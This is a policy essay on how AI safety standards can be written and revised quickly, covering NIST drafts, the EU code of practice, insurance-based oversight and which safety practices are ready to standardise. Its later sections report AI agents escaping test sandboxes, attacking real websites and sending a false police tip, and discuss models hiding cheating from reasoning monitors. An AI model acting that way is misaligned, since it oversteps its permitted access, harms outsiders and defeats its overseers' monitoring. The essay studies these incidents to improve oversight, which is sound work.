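A performance standard is less vague if someone can measure the result. Suppose a standard requires models to refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests, and one model refuses 97 out of 100 in a test. With so few requests, its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 92% to 99%, so it may not meet the standard. If it refused 970 out of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 96% to 98%, and the developer could be fairly confident that the model met the standard.

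A larger test helps only if its questions resemble what attackers would ask. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions, and that common testing practices often fail to quantify the uncertainty. According to *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026), NIST warns in another draft that automated benchmarks work best on stable tasks with answers that testers can verify, and less well on tasks that keep changing or involve people.

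A performance standard for the danger that a model helps a novice make a weapon would need a way to measure uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person can do. NIST published draft guidance on measuring uplift only on 24 November 2026, and is still asking for comments (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI). Until people agree on how to measure uplift, a standard that sets a maximum would seem more precise than it is.

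The EU code avoids the problem by letting developers define the result. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) requires each developer to describe and justify its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, praised the code as "very outcome focused", which leaves room for new methods. But two developers could follow the code and accept very different levels of risk.

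### Let other groups write the details that change fastest

Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal standards bodies handle established issues and leave fast-changing technical details to government AI institutes and industry groups. They base this on 50 interviews with people who write formal standards, work for competing organisations, or use standards in companies and governments. They included all three groups because people who write standards for a living may favour more of them. One interviewee said that some of these people see every problem as one for ISO to solve.

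Their case study was fairness in large language models, which shows how new technology can unsettle a fairly mature subject. For older AI systems that classify people, such as software that selects job applicants, engineers can count how many people from each demographic group the software selects, then correct the data or the program. A language model produces text for thousands of different uses, so there may be nothing comparable to count, and many products built on the same model can inherit its biases.

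The interviewees thought that formal standards bodies had good reputations and careful procedures, but described four difficulties. Few companies had a reason to adopt AI standards, many of the people affected could not afford to help write them, the procedures were too slow, and committees were used to settling technical disagreements, not disagreements about values. One participant pointed out that deploying a system built to a standard that followed the American four-fifths rule would be illegal in the UK. An international standard that included this rule would therefore be wrong for Britain, even if the committee did the technical work well.

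Roberts and Ziosi considered two other remedies. Newer organisations could replace the formal bodies, as the IETF did for internet standards. But AI safety standards need more outside pressure than internet standards did, and formal bodies can help supply it through their links with governments and certifiers. ISO could also use its accelerated procedures more, but these would still be slower than AI development and would weaken the scrutiny that gives ISO its reputation.

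If organisations divided the work, an industry group such as MLCommons could replace an outdated bias benchmark within months without the formal committee having to reopen its text. The organisations would need to work together closely. MLCommons already had a formal link with the ISO/IEC committee on AI, but the government institutes' relationships with standards bodies appeared weak.

The interviews are good evidence of what goes wrong in standards committees, about which there is little public data, but weaker evidence for the remedy, because nobody has yet tried it for advanced AI on a large scale. Roberts and Ziosi also warn that one case can't represent all of AI safety. Fairness depends on values and national law, so countries might agree more easily on a test of whether an AI system helps with biological weapons.

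The division also shifts power away from the formal body. If the formal standard requires "a current benchmark", the group that chooses the benchmark largely decides which models pass. The formal body's voting rules and rights of objection would then apply only to the general part of the standard, which matters less.

### Publish a draft that is easy to change

ISO can publish a Technical Specification before its experts fully agree, so that companies can try it out. Under the "Publicly Available Specification" procedure, an outside organisation writes a specification and submits it to ISO and IEC for approval. This saves the committee most of the drafting, but the committee examines the text less thoroughly, so a company has a better chance of getting its own practice approved as the official one.

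In March 2025, NIST began trying to speed up the earliest stage of developing formal standards. It writes a "zero draft", a thorough proposal based on public comments, and submits it to a standards body, which takes over. NIST initially offered four topics and chose two: how to document AI models and datasets, and how to test AI systems.

| Step for the documentation draft | Date | Months since the project began |
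|---|---|---|
| NIST announces the project | March 2025 | 0 |
| Outline | September 2025 | 6 |
| First full draft | July 2026 | 16 |
| Comments close | September 2026 | 18 |

NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) set out the structure, which *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) turned into a full draft. The document on testing was still only an outline at the end of July 2026. It will offer a general framework but not focus on particular testing methods.

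The formal procedure starts only after a zero draft is finished. NIST plans to send the documentation draft to the committee that represents the United States in ISO and IEC's work on AI. That committee would then have to propose it as a new project. If the international committee accepted it in early 2027, ISO rules would allow until early 2030 for the final vote. The zero draft would save time only if it left the experts with less to write and argue about. Dunietz, who heads the project, told a standards audience in 2026 that NIST was excited to see whether the process could speed things up (*AI Standards Zero Drafts*), but it is too early to know.

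The documentation draft has two features that could make mistakes easier to correct. First, it covers models and datasets but leaves out whole AI systems, because NIST judged that companies' practices for documenting whole systems were less mature. Second, it consists of basic templates and "profiles" that extend them. Experts in medical AI, for example, could add requirements in a profile without reopening the templates for everyone else. However, NIST does not expect to maintain the document after submitting it. If the international committee rejected the draft or took years over it, the text could go out of date with nobody responsible for correcting it.

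A government agency can work much faster if it doesn't aim for a formal standard. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices built on a workshop NIST held in May, ExecutiveGov reports.

But people may rely on a provisional document as if it were final. When NIST published a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity, Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* warned that regulators and people suing companies could use the draft as a "de facto benchmark". Lawyers have some interest in making drafts sound important to their clients, but federal rules already require contractors to follow another NIST document, its catalogue of security controls, as Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data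 Center Security* notes. Once contracts cite a particular version of a document, correcting the text doesn't change what companies have to do.

### Set a date when the rule ends

Suppose a committee reviews a standard every five years, and a researcher finds a serious flaw in its test after one year. If the committee acts only at its reviews, companies will use the flawed test for four more years. If the standard expires after two years unless the committee renews it, companies will use the flawed test for only one more year.

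An expiry date is stronger than a review date, because a committee can finish a review without agreeing on any change. An expiry date stops a company that likes the old test from keeping it by prolonging the argument, but it also lets a company that wants no test at all prolong the argument until the standard lapses.

Frequent renewal also takes up experts' time. If renewing a standard takes nine months, a committee whose standard expires every year will spend three-quarters of its time renewing it, even when nothing has changed. One solution is to give an expiry date only to the parts that go out of date quickly. A standard could permanently require developers to test for biological risk but approve each test for only 18 months. After that, a developer would have to use a newer approved test or justify its own choice, so it couldn't stop testing just because the committee was late.

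Under the EU code, a developer has to reassess its own safety framework at least every 12 months after its model goes on sale, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate, for example after a serious incident or because the model has gained new abilities. The assessment must also consider how the developer expects to build and use its models over the next 12 months. Combining a yearly deadline with earlier reviews when needed suits AI better than a fixed date alone, since an important change can come a month after a review. But the developer decides whether it has a reason to start early.

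### Accept other methods that work as well

A standard can name one method and still let a company use another if it shows that the alternative is at least as safe. The American headlamp rule had no such option for adaptive lamps, so manufacturers had to wait almost nine years for a revision. If it had, a manufacturer could have sold adaptive lamps as soon as it proved that they lit the road well without dazzling anyone.

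The EU code supports alternative methods in principle. One of its recitals, the introductory statements that explain its purpose, recognises developers that achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means". If the alternative is also more efficient, it deserves consideration for wider use. The recital doesn't specify how much evidence a developer needs or how soon the regulator must answer, so a cautious developer may prefer to follow the measures as written.

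A second EU code, on marking AI-generated content, is more specific. According to the National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*, the code, published in June 2026, allows companies to use a different marking technique if they can prove to the authorities that it is as robust, reliable, effective and compatible with other systems. An earlier draft made forensic detection compulsory, but the final code makes it optional because the technology is not yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements.

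The drawback of this flexibility is that proving two methods equally safe can be harder than following either, particularly for a small company. The regulator also needs staff who can judge the proof. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, warned that the success of the code for general-purpose models would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the rules for these models until 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). There is little evidence yet of how it will treat an unusual method.

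#### How the EU wrote the code in nine months

The European Commission appointed independent AI experts to lead the drafting. They finished nine months later, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, and the chairs published three drafts before the final version, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. For the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs collected comments through surveys, working groups and workshops with the companies that develop the models.

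IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* notes that the code was due in May 2025. It came out on 10 July, only three weeks before the legal duties it supports began. Even so, it took less than a quarter of the 38 months the committee needed for EN 18286. The chairs could reject an objection after considering it, whereas a standards committee has to seek consensus. They also left many details open by asking for "appropriate" measures, which a harmonised standard is supposed to avoid.

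The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Following it helps a developer show that it complies with the AI Act, but is not conclusive evidence. Errors in the code therefore do less harm, because the regulator can still object to a practice that turns out to be unsafe. The drawback is that developers get less certainty from following the code.

Most leading Western developers signed the code anyway. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign. A later list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter covers only the most advanced models, so most of the smaller signatories are unlikely to need it. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code could harm innovation in Europe. Signing is voluntary,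 but according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that don't sign have to show compliance in other ways, such as independent evaluations and extensive documentation, and may face closer scrutiny.

Outsiders can add detail without waiting for the EU. By August 2025, METR had published an example of a safety framework based mainly on the code, which any developer may copy or change. The EU also clarifies the code through a taskforce of signatories, which the AI Office chairs. At the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the Office said that data on how people use a model can form part of the monitoring that developers must do after release. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the Office also said developers may rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Such clauses generally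 let a developer argue that its model adds little to the danger from models already available.

The Office published its report of the meeting on 3 August, 17 days later. Interpretation can therefore clear up an ambiguity within weeks, while a formal revision could hardly be that quick. But it can't fix a measure that is clearly written but wrong. The signatories also hear the explanation before anyone else.

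### Let insurers set the requirements

An insurer that requires its customers to meet a standard can change the requirement without a committee's agreement when a policy comes up for renewal, often after a year. A company that finds one insurer's requirements outdated can also look for another insurer.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue for this approach to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little or no human supervision. They want expert bodies to write detailed standards for agents and accredit independent auditors. Insurers would use the audits to decide whom to cover and what to charge. Their main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the new dangers of electricity. They also cite a project that developed best practices from pooled data on medical malpractice claims, and they credit it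 with helping to reduce deaths sharply.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. But they acknowledge that insurers usually learn from past claims, and that agents improve so quickly that old claims soon become a poor guide to new agents. Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely on tests of the agents as well, which again raises the problem of how to measure safety.

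Insurers don't yet seem to judge this risk well. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys' questions differed, but the gap suggests that some underwriters are too optimistic.

An insurer also has too little reason to prevent the worst disasters, because a policy pays only up to a limit. Suppose an accident would cost the public $100 billion, the policy pays at most $1 billion, and a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. On average, the safeguard saves the public $500 million a year but the insurer only $5 million. If the safeguard costs $50 million a year, it is well worth having, but the insurer has no financial reason to demand it.

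Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could lead thousands of customers to file claims at once. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers consider excluding such losses for now, but an insurer that excludes a loss has no reason to set standards to prevent it. For the largest risks, they propose alternatives such as government support or a mutual insurer for frontier developers. In a mutual, the developers would share one another's losses, so each would have a reason to insist that the others test their models.

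#### Certifiers that compete to be lenient

A private certifier that doesn't sell insurance loses much less than one that does when a product it certified fails. Suppose two certifiers charge the same fee, but one rejects 30% of applicants and the other rejects 5%. A developer that isn't sure of passing will choose the second, and the first will lose business until it relaxes its checks. Allowing several certifiers to revise their own requirements could then weaken standards each year instead of improving them.

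Customers may prefer a certificate from the stricter auditor, but only if they can tell which auditor is stricter, which is difficult when accidents are rare. Insurers can also have a reason to be lenient if they want to win customers now and expect the claims to come years later. Accrediting auditors, as Trout and colleagues recommend, would set a minimum level of competence. A regulator could go further by assigning each developer an auditor, to prevent developers from choosing lenient ones, and by having a second auditor recheck a few results.

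### Are fast groups easier to capture?

A small group can correct a mistake quickly because few people can block the change, but this also makes it easier for a large company to get its way. Roberts and Ziosi warn that ISO's accelerated procedures risk corporate capture, and the EU's October 2025 fast track drew similar concerns about its small drafting group.

| Document | Time to publication | Who settled the text |
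|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | 38 months from the EU's request | National standards bodies, by vote |
| EU code of practice | About 9 months from the chairs' appointment | Independent chairs, after public drafts |
| US practices for AI incidents | About 5 months from a workshop | Three government agencies, with comments from a consortium |

Speed does remove some protection, but slow committees are also vulnerable to capture. One expert whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. Some large companies also place their experts on several national committees, which lets them influence more than one country's vote.

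Who makes the final decision may matter more than how long it takes. The chairs of the EU code were independent, so developers could argue with them but not outvote them. The taskforce that now discusses how to apply the code is more exposed to industry influence, because its members are the companies that have to follow it. The AI Office chairs the meetings and publishes reports, but critics who weren't there can respond only afterwards.

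Several safeguards would take little time. NIST makes all comments on its zero drafts part of the public record, so readers can see which company asked for which change. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries, better training for newcomers, and formal credit that counts towards academics' careers. A six-month project also costs less to attend than a six-year one, so the same grant would pay for more critics to take part.

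Wider participation can cause delay. Some interviewees said new members had joined committees late and reopened questions the others had nearly settled. NIST tries to avoid this by collecting comments before the formal committee starts. But some of the civil society experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed doubted that comments would give them real influence without full participation in the committee. A fast group could partly address this concern by giving independent experts a few permanent seats from the start and publishing its reasons whenever it rejects an objection.

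## Which AI safety practices are ready for a standard

Before standardising an AI safety practice, a committee should ask whether the practice works, how soon something better will replace it, how much safety people lose while developers each do it differently, and how fast the committee could correct a mistake. Nobody has measured these things for AI, so the timing model can only guide a judgement. Practices for describing what happened are generally more ready for a standard than practices for measuring what a model can do, because a good incident form can outlast several generations of models, while a difficult test may become too easy within a year.

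### Incident reporting

NIST, NSA and CISA's voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) gives developers a shared definition of one kind of accident, the "control incident". This is an event in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. For example, an agent causes a control incident if it leaves its test environment and attacks someone else's website. If a firewall stops it at the last moment, the event is a near miss, which the US agencies also ask developers to report.

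Counts of such incidents still vary widely. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Its writer, an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts more than 80. The gap may come partly from undisclosed cases and partly from different ways of counting. For example, an agent attacking five websites in one test could count as one incident or five.

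The same article describes long delays. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one. A deadline for telling victims might have helped Australia, but it wouldn't have helped with the false tip, because Anthropic didn't know about it. A reporting standard therefore needs to cover how developers look for incidents as well as how they report them.

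The agencies' definition leaves out actions that an outsider caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page for the agent to read. This exclusion helps researchers who want to know why agents misbehave on their own. But the victim suffers the same harm either way, so a reporting form should probably cover both kinds of action and include a field for the cause.

The agencies left severity scores for later work. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a scale for a related problem, jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale gives a jailbreak 0 to 3 points on each of four criteria: how much it adds to what a cyberattacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The added ability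 matters most, so a jailbreak that anyone could find and use still gets a low rating if attackers already have equally good tools.

This makes ratings hard to compare over time. A jailbreak that scores 3 in 2026 might score 0 in 2028, when better tools are available to everyone. Anyone who pools several years of ratings will need each case's date and description. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

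A mistake in a reporting form does little harm, because developers only fill in a useless box or leave out something useful until the next version. NIST is still learning what the form should contain. It held a workshop in May with more than 400 participants and plans to update its general guidance on cybersecurity incidents, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The new guidance may have separate parts for cyberattacks on AI systems and for harm from misuse or malfunction, and NIST plans related guidance on autonomous agents (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

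A committee could standardise the basic definitions and deadlines for incident reporting now and add a severity scale later. The main uncertainty is whether companies would report honestly. If a report could lead to a lawsuit, a company has a reason to call an incident a near miss.

### Baseline security

Developers already know many of the security measures they need. These include giving each person and program only the access their task requires, managing passwords and access keys carefully, and keeping a clean backup of their systems. The October practices take these measures from existing cybersecurity guidance, which companies in many industries have followed for years.

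The public is much less safe when developers' security differs, because a thief can target the developer with the weakest security. Suppose ten developers have equally dangerous models. Nine each have a 1% chance per year of having their model stolen, and the tenth has a 10% chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 18% per year. Halving the risk at all nine of the more secure developers lowers this to 14%, while bringing the tenth up to their current level lowers it to just under 10%. A common minimum would therefore reduce the risk more here than further improvements by the leaders.

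Long use doesn't prove that a security rule works, as forced password changes showed. A standard should state its goal and let a company use a different method if it can show that the method works as well. A standard could build on the five levels of security that the research organisation RAND has defined for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The chief executive of the software company Coder mentions these levels in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*.

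Ordinary security measures mostly protect a company from outsiders, but an AI agent may attack from inside. Under the October practices, operators should expect agents to frequently find and exploit security mistakes. Nobody knows how well the usual measures will work against much more capable agents. This uncertainty is a reason to revise the standard often but not to delay it, because agents can also exploit the simple mistakes that the usual measures prevent.

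### Reporting how a test was done

Suppose developer A reports that its model solved 30 of 100 hacking problems, while developer B reports 50. If A's model had ten minutes per problem and no tools, and B's had an hour and a full set of hacking software, A's model may be the more dangerous one. A standard for reporting evaluation methods would require both developers to describe their set-ups, without prescribing which to use, so that readers could see that the scores aren't comparable.

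Government institutes have already agreed on much of what evaluators should decide and record. Their international network has ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the network's first guide, completed in July 2026 for outside evaluators. The guide covers the purpose of a test, the model's settings, the scoring criteria and the logs to keep. It also covers elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance, for example with better instructions or tools.

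How much to publish is harder to settle. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because developers may later train models on them. Under a standard, auditors could get the full record and the public a shorter one.

Reporting rules could also discourage useful tests if they required too much detail. France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited time start with quick tests and go deeper only when they find signs of something important. Requiring a 40-page report for a one-hour test would make that approach impractical, so the required detail should depend on how much the result matters.

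Describing tests is probably the practice most ready for a standard. A description doesn't make a model safer by itself, but it takes little work compared with running the test, and it helps researchers find out which tests work. If the committee leaves out a question, it can add it later. The network is already planning more guidance, especially on testing agents, so the list will grow.

### Isolating test environments

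Testers find out whether a model can hack into computers by letting it try in a sandbox, an environment that should be closed off from real systems. In 2026, several developers disclosed that models had reached systems outside the sandbox during testing.

Four of them had used the same contractor, Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Anthropic attributed its cases to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. The test machines had internet access, although the models had been told they did not. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* described a similar case at OpenAI, in which a made-up target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one as if it were part of the exercise.

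Irregular said that a single fault in its test environment caused the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. It told the four companies in late July, but they informed the public separately over about seven weeks, with Google last, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). In early August, Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. If contractors had to report such faults to a common body, other developers could check their own tests immediately.

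Other incidents had different causes, so no single rule would have prevented them all.

| What went wrong | Where | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| A test environment was online when it should have been offline | Irregular's tests for four developers | Checking the connection from inside before each test |
| Models broke out through an unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | OpenAI's own test in July | Several separate barriers, and monitoring in case they fail |
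| Agents with permitted internet access acted against real people | The UK's AISI | Narrower access and live monitoring |

#### What testers have changed since

After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. It could resume most of its work by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A testing organisation can therefore change its own rules within a couple of months.

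OpenAI now believes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes cutting whole groups of computers off from the internet and having the company's strongest models try to break out.

The voluntary US guidance is the closest thing to common rules. NIST, the NSA and CISA advise testers to limit an agent's internet access to an approved list of destinations where possible, route that traffic through a monitored gateway, and build in ways to stop the agent quickly. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that testers should plant "canaries", traps that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its limits. After an incident, testers should check that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls work before restarting the agent.

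Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, gives similar advice. It recommends short-lived access keys that testers can cancel quickly, and warns against relying only on instructions to the model. The Irregular cases support that warning. Telling a model it was offline didn't disconnect it, and may have made it more willing to attack a target it thought was imaginary.

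#### What a standard could fix now

These documents share the main goals of limiting what an agent can reach, monitoring what it does, and being able to stop it. They differ on details, such as whether an agent should have any internet access. A total ban would be safer, but some tests need the internet to show what a real attacker could do. A standard could keep agents offline by default and require a written reason and live monitoring for exceptions.

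Comparing the strength of different sandboxes is harder. Coder's chief executive describes a scheme, published in March 2026 and still under review, that divides a sandbox into seven layers, such as the network, files and credentials, and scores the strength of each from 0 (no protection) to 4. An average of these scores could be misleading, because a sandbox with six layers at 4 and an open internet connection at 0 would average 3.4 even though an agent could escape through that connection. A standard based on such scores would need a minimum for each layer.

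Testers should also record how they set up each test, as SC Media's commentary argues, so that they can find the affected tests if they later discover a fault. Anthropic had to review more than 141,000 test runs to find three cases in which a model had reached real systems. At one minute per run, a person would need about 2,350 hours. Software can do most of this work, and it can search much faster if each run has a record of its network settings and environment version.

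A committee could therefore standardise the goals, the connection check and the records now. The barriers belong in a technical specification, because a barrier that contains today's models may not contain next year's. The case for acting soon is strong because the people harmed by a bad sandbox are outsiders who never agreed to the test.

### Capability evaluations

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped supporting SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that it had helped create in August 2024. Its auditors examined the 138 problems that models failed most often and found that at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training, so they could pass by remembering the answers. A score could therefore be too low or too high. OpenAI withdrew support for another coding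 benchmark the same year.

SWE-bench Verified lasted only 18 months as a trusted measure, even though software engineers had checked its problems before its release. A committee that started writing a standard around it in August 2024 and took the three years that ISO allows would have published more than a year after OpenAI gave up on the test. Programming is also easier to test than most dangers, because a computer can check whether a program works.

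A test can also become too easy to measure the most capable models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a standard required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon of at least 40 hours, METR could not use those tasks to determine reliably which models had reached that threshold.

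The best time to test a model has also changed. Early safety practices focused on testing models before release, but the AI Security Institute now thinks risks are appearing earlier, during development. The models that reached real systems in 2026 were still in training or testing. If a standard had required only pre-release tests, those tests would have come too late to prevent the incidents.

A standard can require developers to test for certain dangers during training and before release, and to explain why their tests are difficult enough. These requirements will probably last, but specific tests go out of date too quickly to include in the standard. Leaving them out means developers will choose different tests, and some will choose easy ones. Common reporting rules would at least make the easy tests visible.

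### Compute thresholds

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and multiplying the result by six.

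For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it takes 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over. The two models would be almost equally capable, but the law would treat them differently.

That is a minor problem, since any threshold has cases close to it. Improving efficiency is a bigger one. Suppose, for illustration, that better training methods halve the operations needed for a given level of ability each year. A model that needed 10²⁵ operations would need only 1.25 × 10²⁴ three years later. It would be just as dangerous but would fall far below the threshold. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the training total.

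Changing the number doesn't fully solve this. Legislators would have to halve the threshold every year to keep covering the same ability, and it would soon include small developers. If they wanted to cover only the leading developers, they would instead have to raise it as those companies used more computing power.

Still, the number of operations is hard to dispute and easy to estimate, even before anyone has built the model. No capability test has all these advantages. The EU Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, classify a model below it as a systemic risk, and accept evidence that a model above it isn't one. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, so the two rules already cover different models.

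A compute threshold is useful for deciding which developers should examine their models closely, provided regulators review it often, but it is a poor basis for choosing the safeguards a model needs.

### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers can have people or software read this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it. An AI system's monitorability is how well people can tell what it is doing from such evidence.

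AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers don't yet understand their limits well, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. OpenAI found in 2026 that monitorability had fallen. If a committee standardised one of these techniques, developers could keep relying on it after it had stopped working.

A careless standard might speed up the decline. If it rated models by how rarely a monitor found suspicious reasoning, a developer could improve its rating by training the model either to stop cheating or to stop writing about cheating. The second method might well be cheaper, and it would improve the rating while making the model more dangerous.

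There is also a case for acting early. If a less readable way of reasoning made models faster or more capable, a developer might adopt it to keep up with a competitor, even if both would prefer to keep the reasoning readable. A common rule could prevent this, but if it comes after developers have built their products around models with unreadable reasoning, they may not want to go back.

A reasonable first step would be to require developers to measure monitorability the same way over time, publish any large drop, and explain what caused it. OpenAI already evaluates monitorability during training and before release. But even this modest rule isn't quite ready for a formal standard, because researchers would first have to agree on how to measure monitorability.

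### Safety frameworks

Safety frameworks combine many of these practices. The policies METR compared set thresholds for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with existing risk management standards. It found that some frameworks covered incident reporting and testing by outsiders, which the general standards rarely or never addressed. The standards were better at explaining what counts as a risk and making sure that someone has the resources to manage it.

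One gap in the frameworks is that a threshold defined only by a model's abilities doesn't show how much risk the developer is accepting. In risk management, a risk depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Suppose a developer sets one threshold where it expects a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, and another where it expects a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000. The average harm is ten deaths a year at the first threshold and one at the second. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers connect each threshold to severity and likelihood, and justify their choice.

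This advice is sensible, but nobody can estimate such probabilities well. A standard that required exact figures would encourage developers to invent them. Several of the memo's authors work for organisations that promote or develop standards, so they may be more optimistic than most about what standards can do. Still, their analysis shows that a committee would have existing work to build on.

#### Two readings of Anthropic's rewrite

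In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, around safety roadmaps and risk reports. It also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

Supporters can see the rewrite as a necessary response to what Anthropic had learned. Its original policy made promises about models that didn't exist yet, and by 2026 the company knew more about them. If Anthropic had paused alone, less careful developers might have continued, and the public would have gained little. A standard that locked in the original policy would have made it harder to correct.

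Critics can see it as proof that voluntary commitments need a fixed minimum. A company has the strongest reason to drop a promise to pause when keeping it is expensive, which is also when the promise matters most. Competitors face the same pressure, so each may weaken its policy because it expects the others to.

The two readings fit different parts of the rewrite. Changing how a company plans and reports its safety work looks like learning, and a standard should leave room for it. But a condition about competitors reflects a problem that no company can solve alone, not new evidence on whether a safeguard works, and common rules are meant for such problems. Companies sometimes stop without such a rule. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, but this was after its agents had attacked another company.

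The practice is also still changing quickly. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI expects its first guidelines to change, and would like the documents to eventually become safety cases like those used in aviation, which are structured arguments that the risk is acceptable.

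A minimum standard could therefore specify what a framework must contain without fixing the thresholds. Developers would have to publish the framework, explain their thresholds, have an outsider review it and announce in advance any change that weakened it. These requirements would give others time to object before a developer dropped a pledge, but wouldn't stop the developer from dropping it. That would take a binding rule on when to pause, and nobody has yet agreed on one.

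### Auditors need something to check

Waiting to standardise has a drawback because lawmakers have already started to require audits. Illinois will require them from 2028, and California passed laws in 2026 on AI verifiers and auditors. A new ISO standard might not be ready until 2030, so auditors in Illinois will have to start with something else.

The voluntary White House accord raises the same problem sooner. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* appears to discuss this accord. The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", give an internal team the power to carry them out, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work. They can choose their auditor, who doesn't need a government licence.

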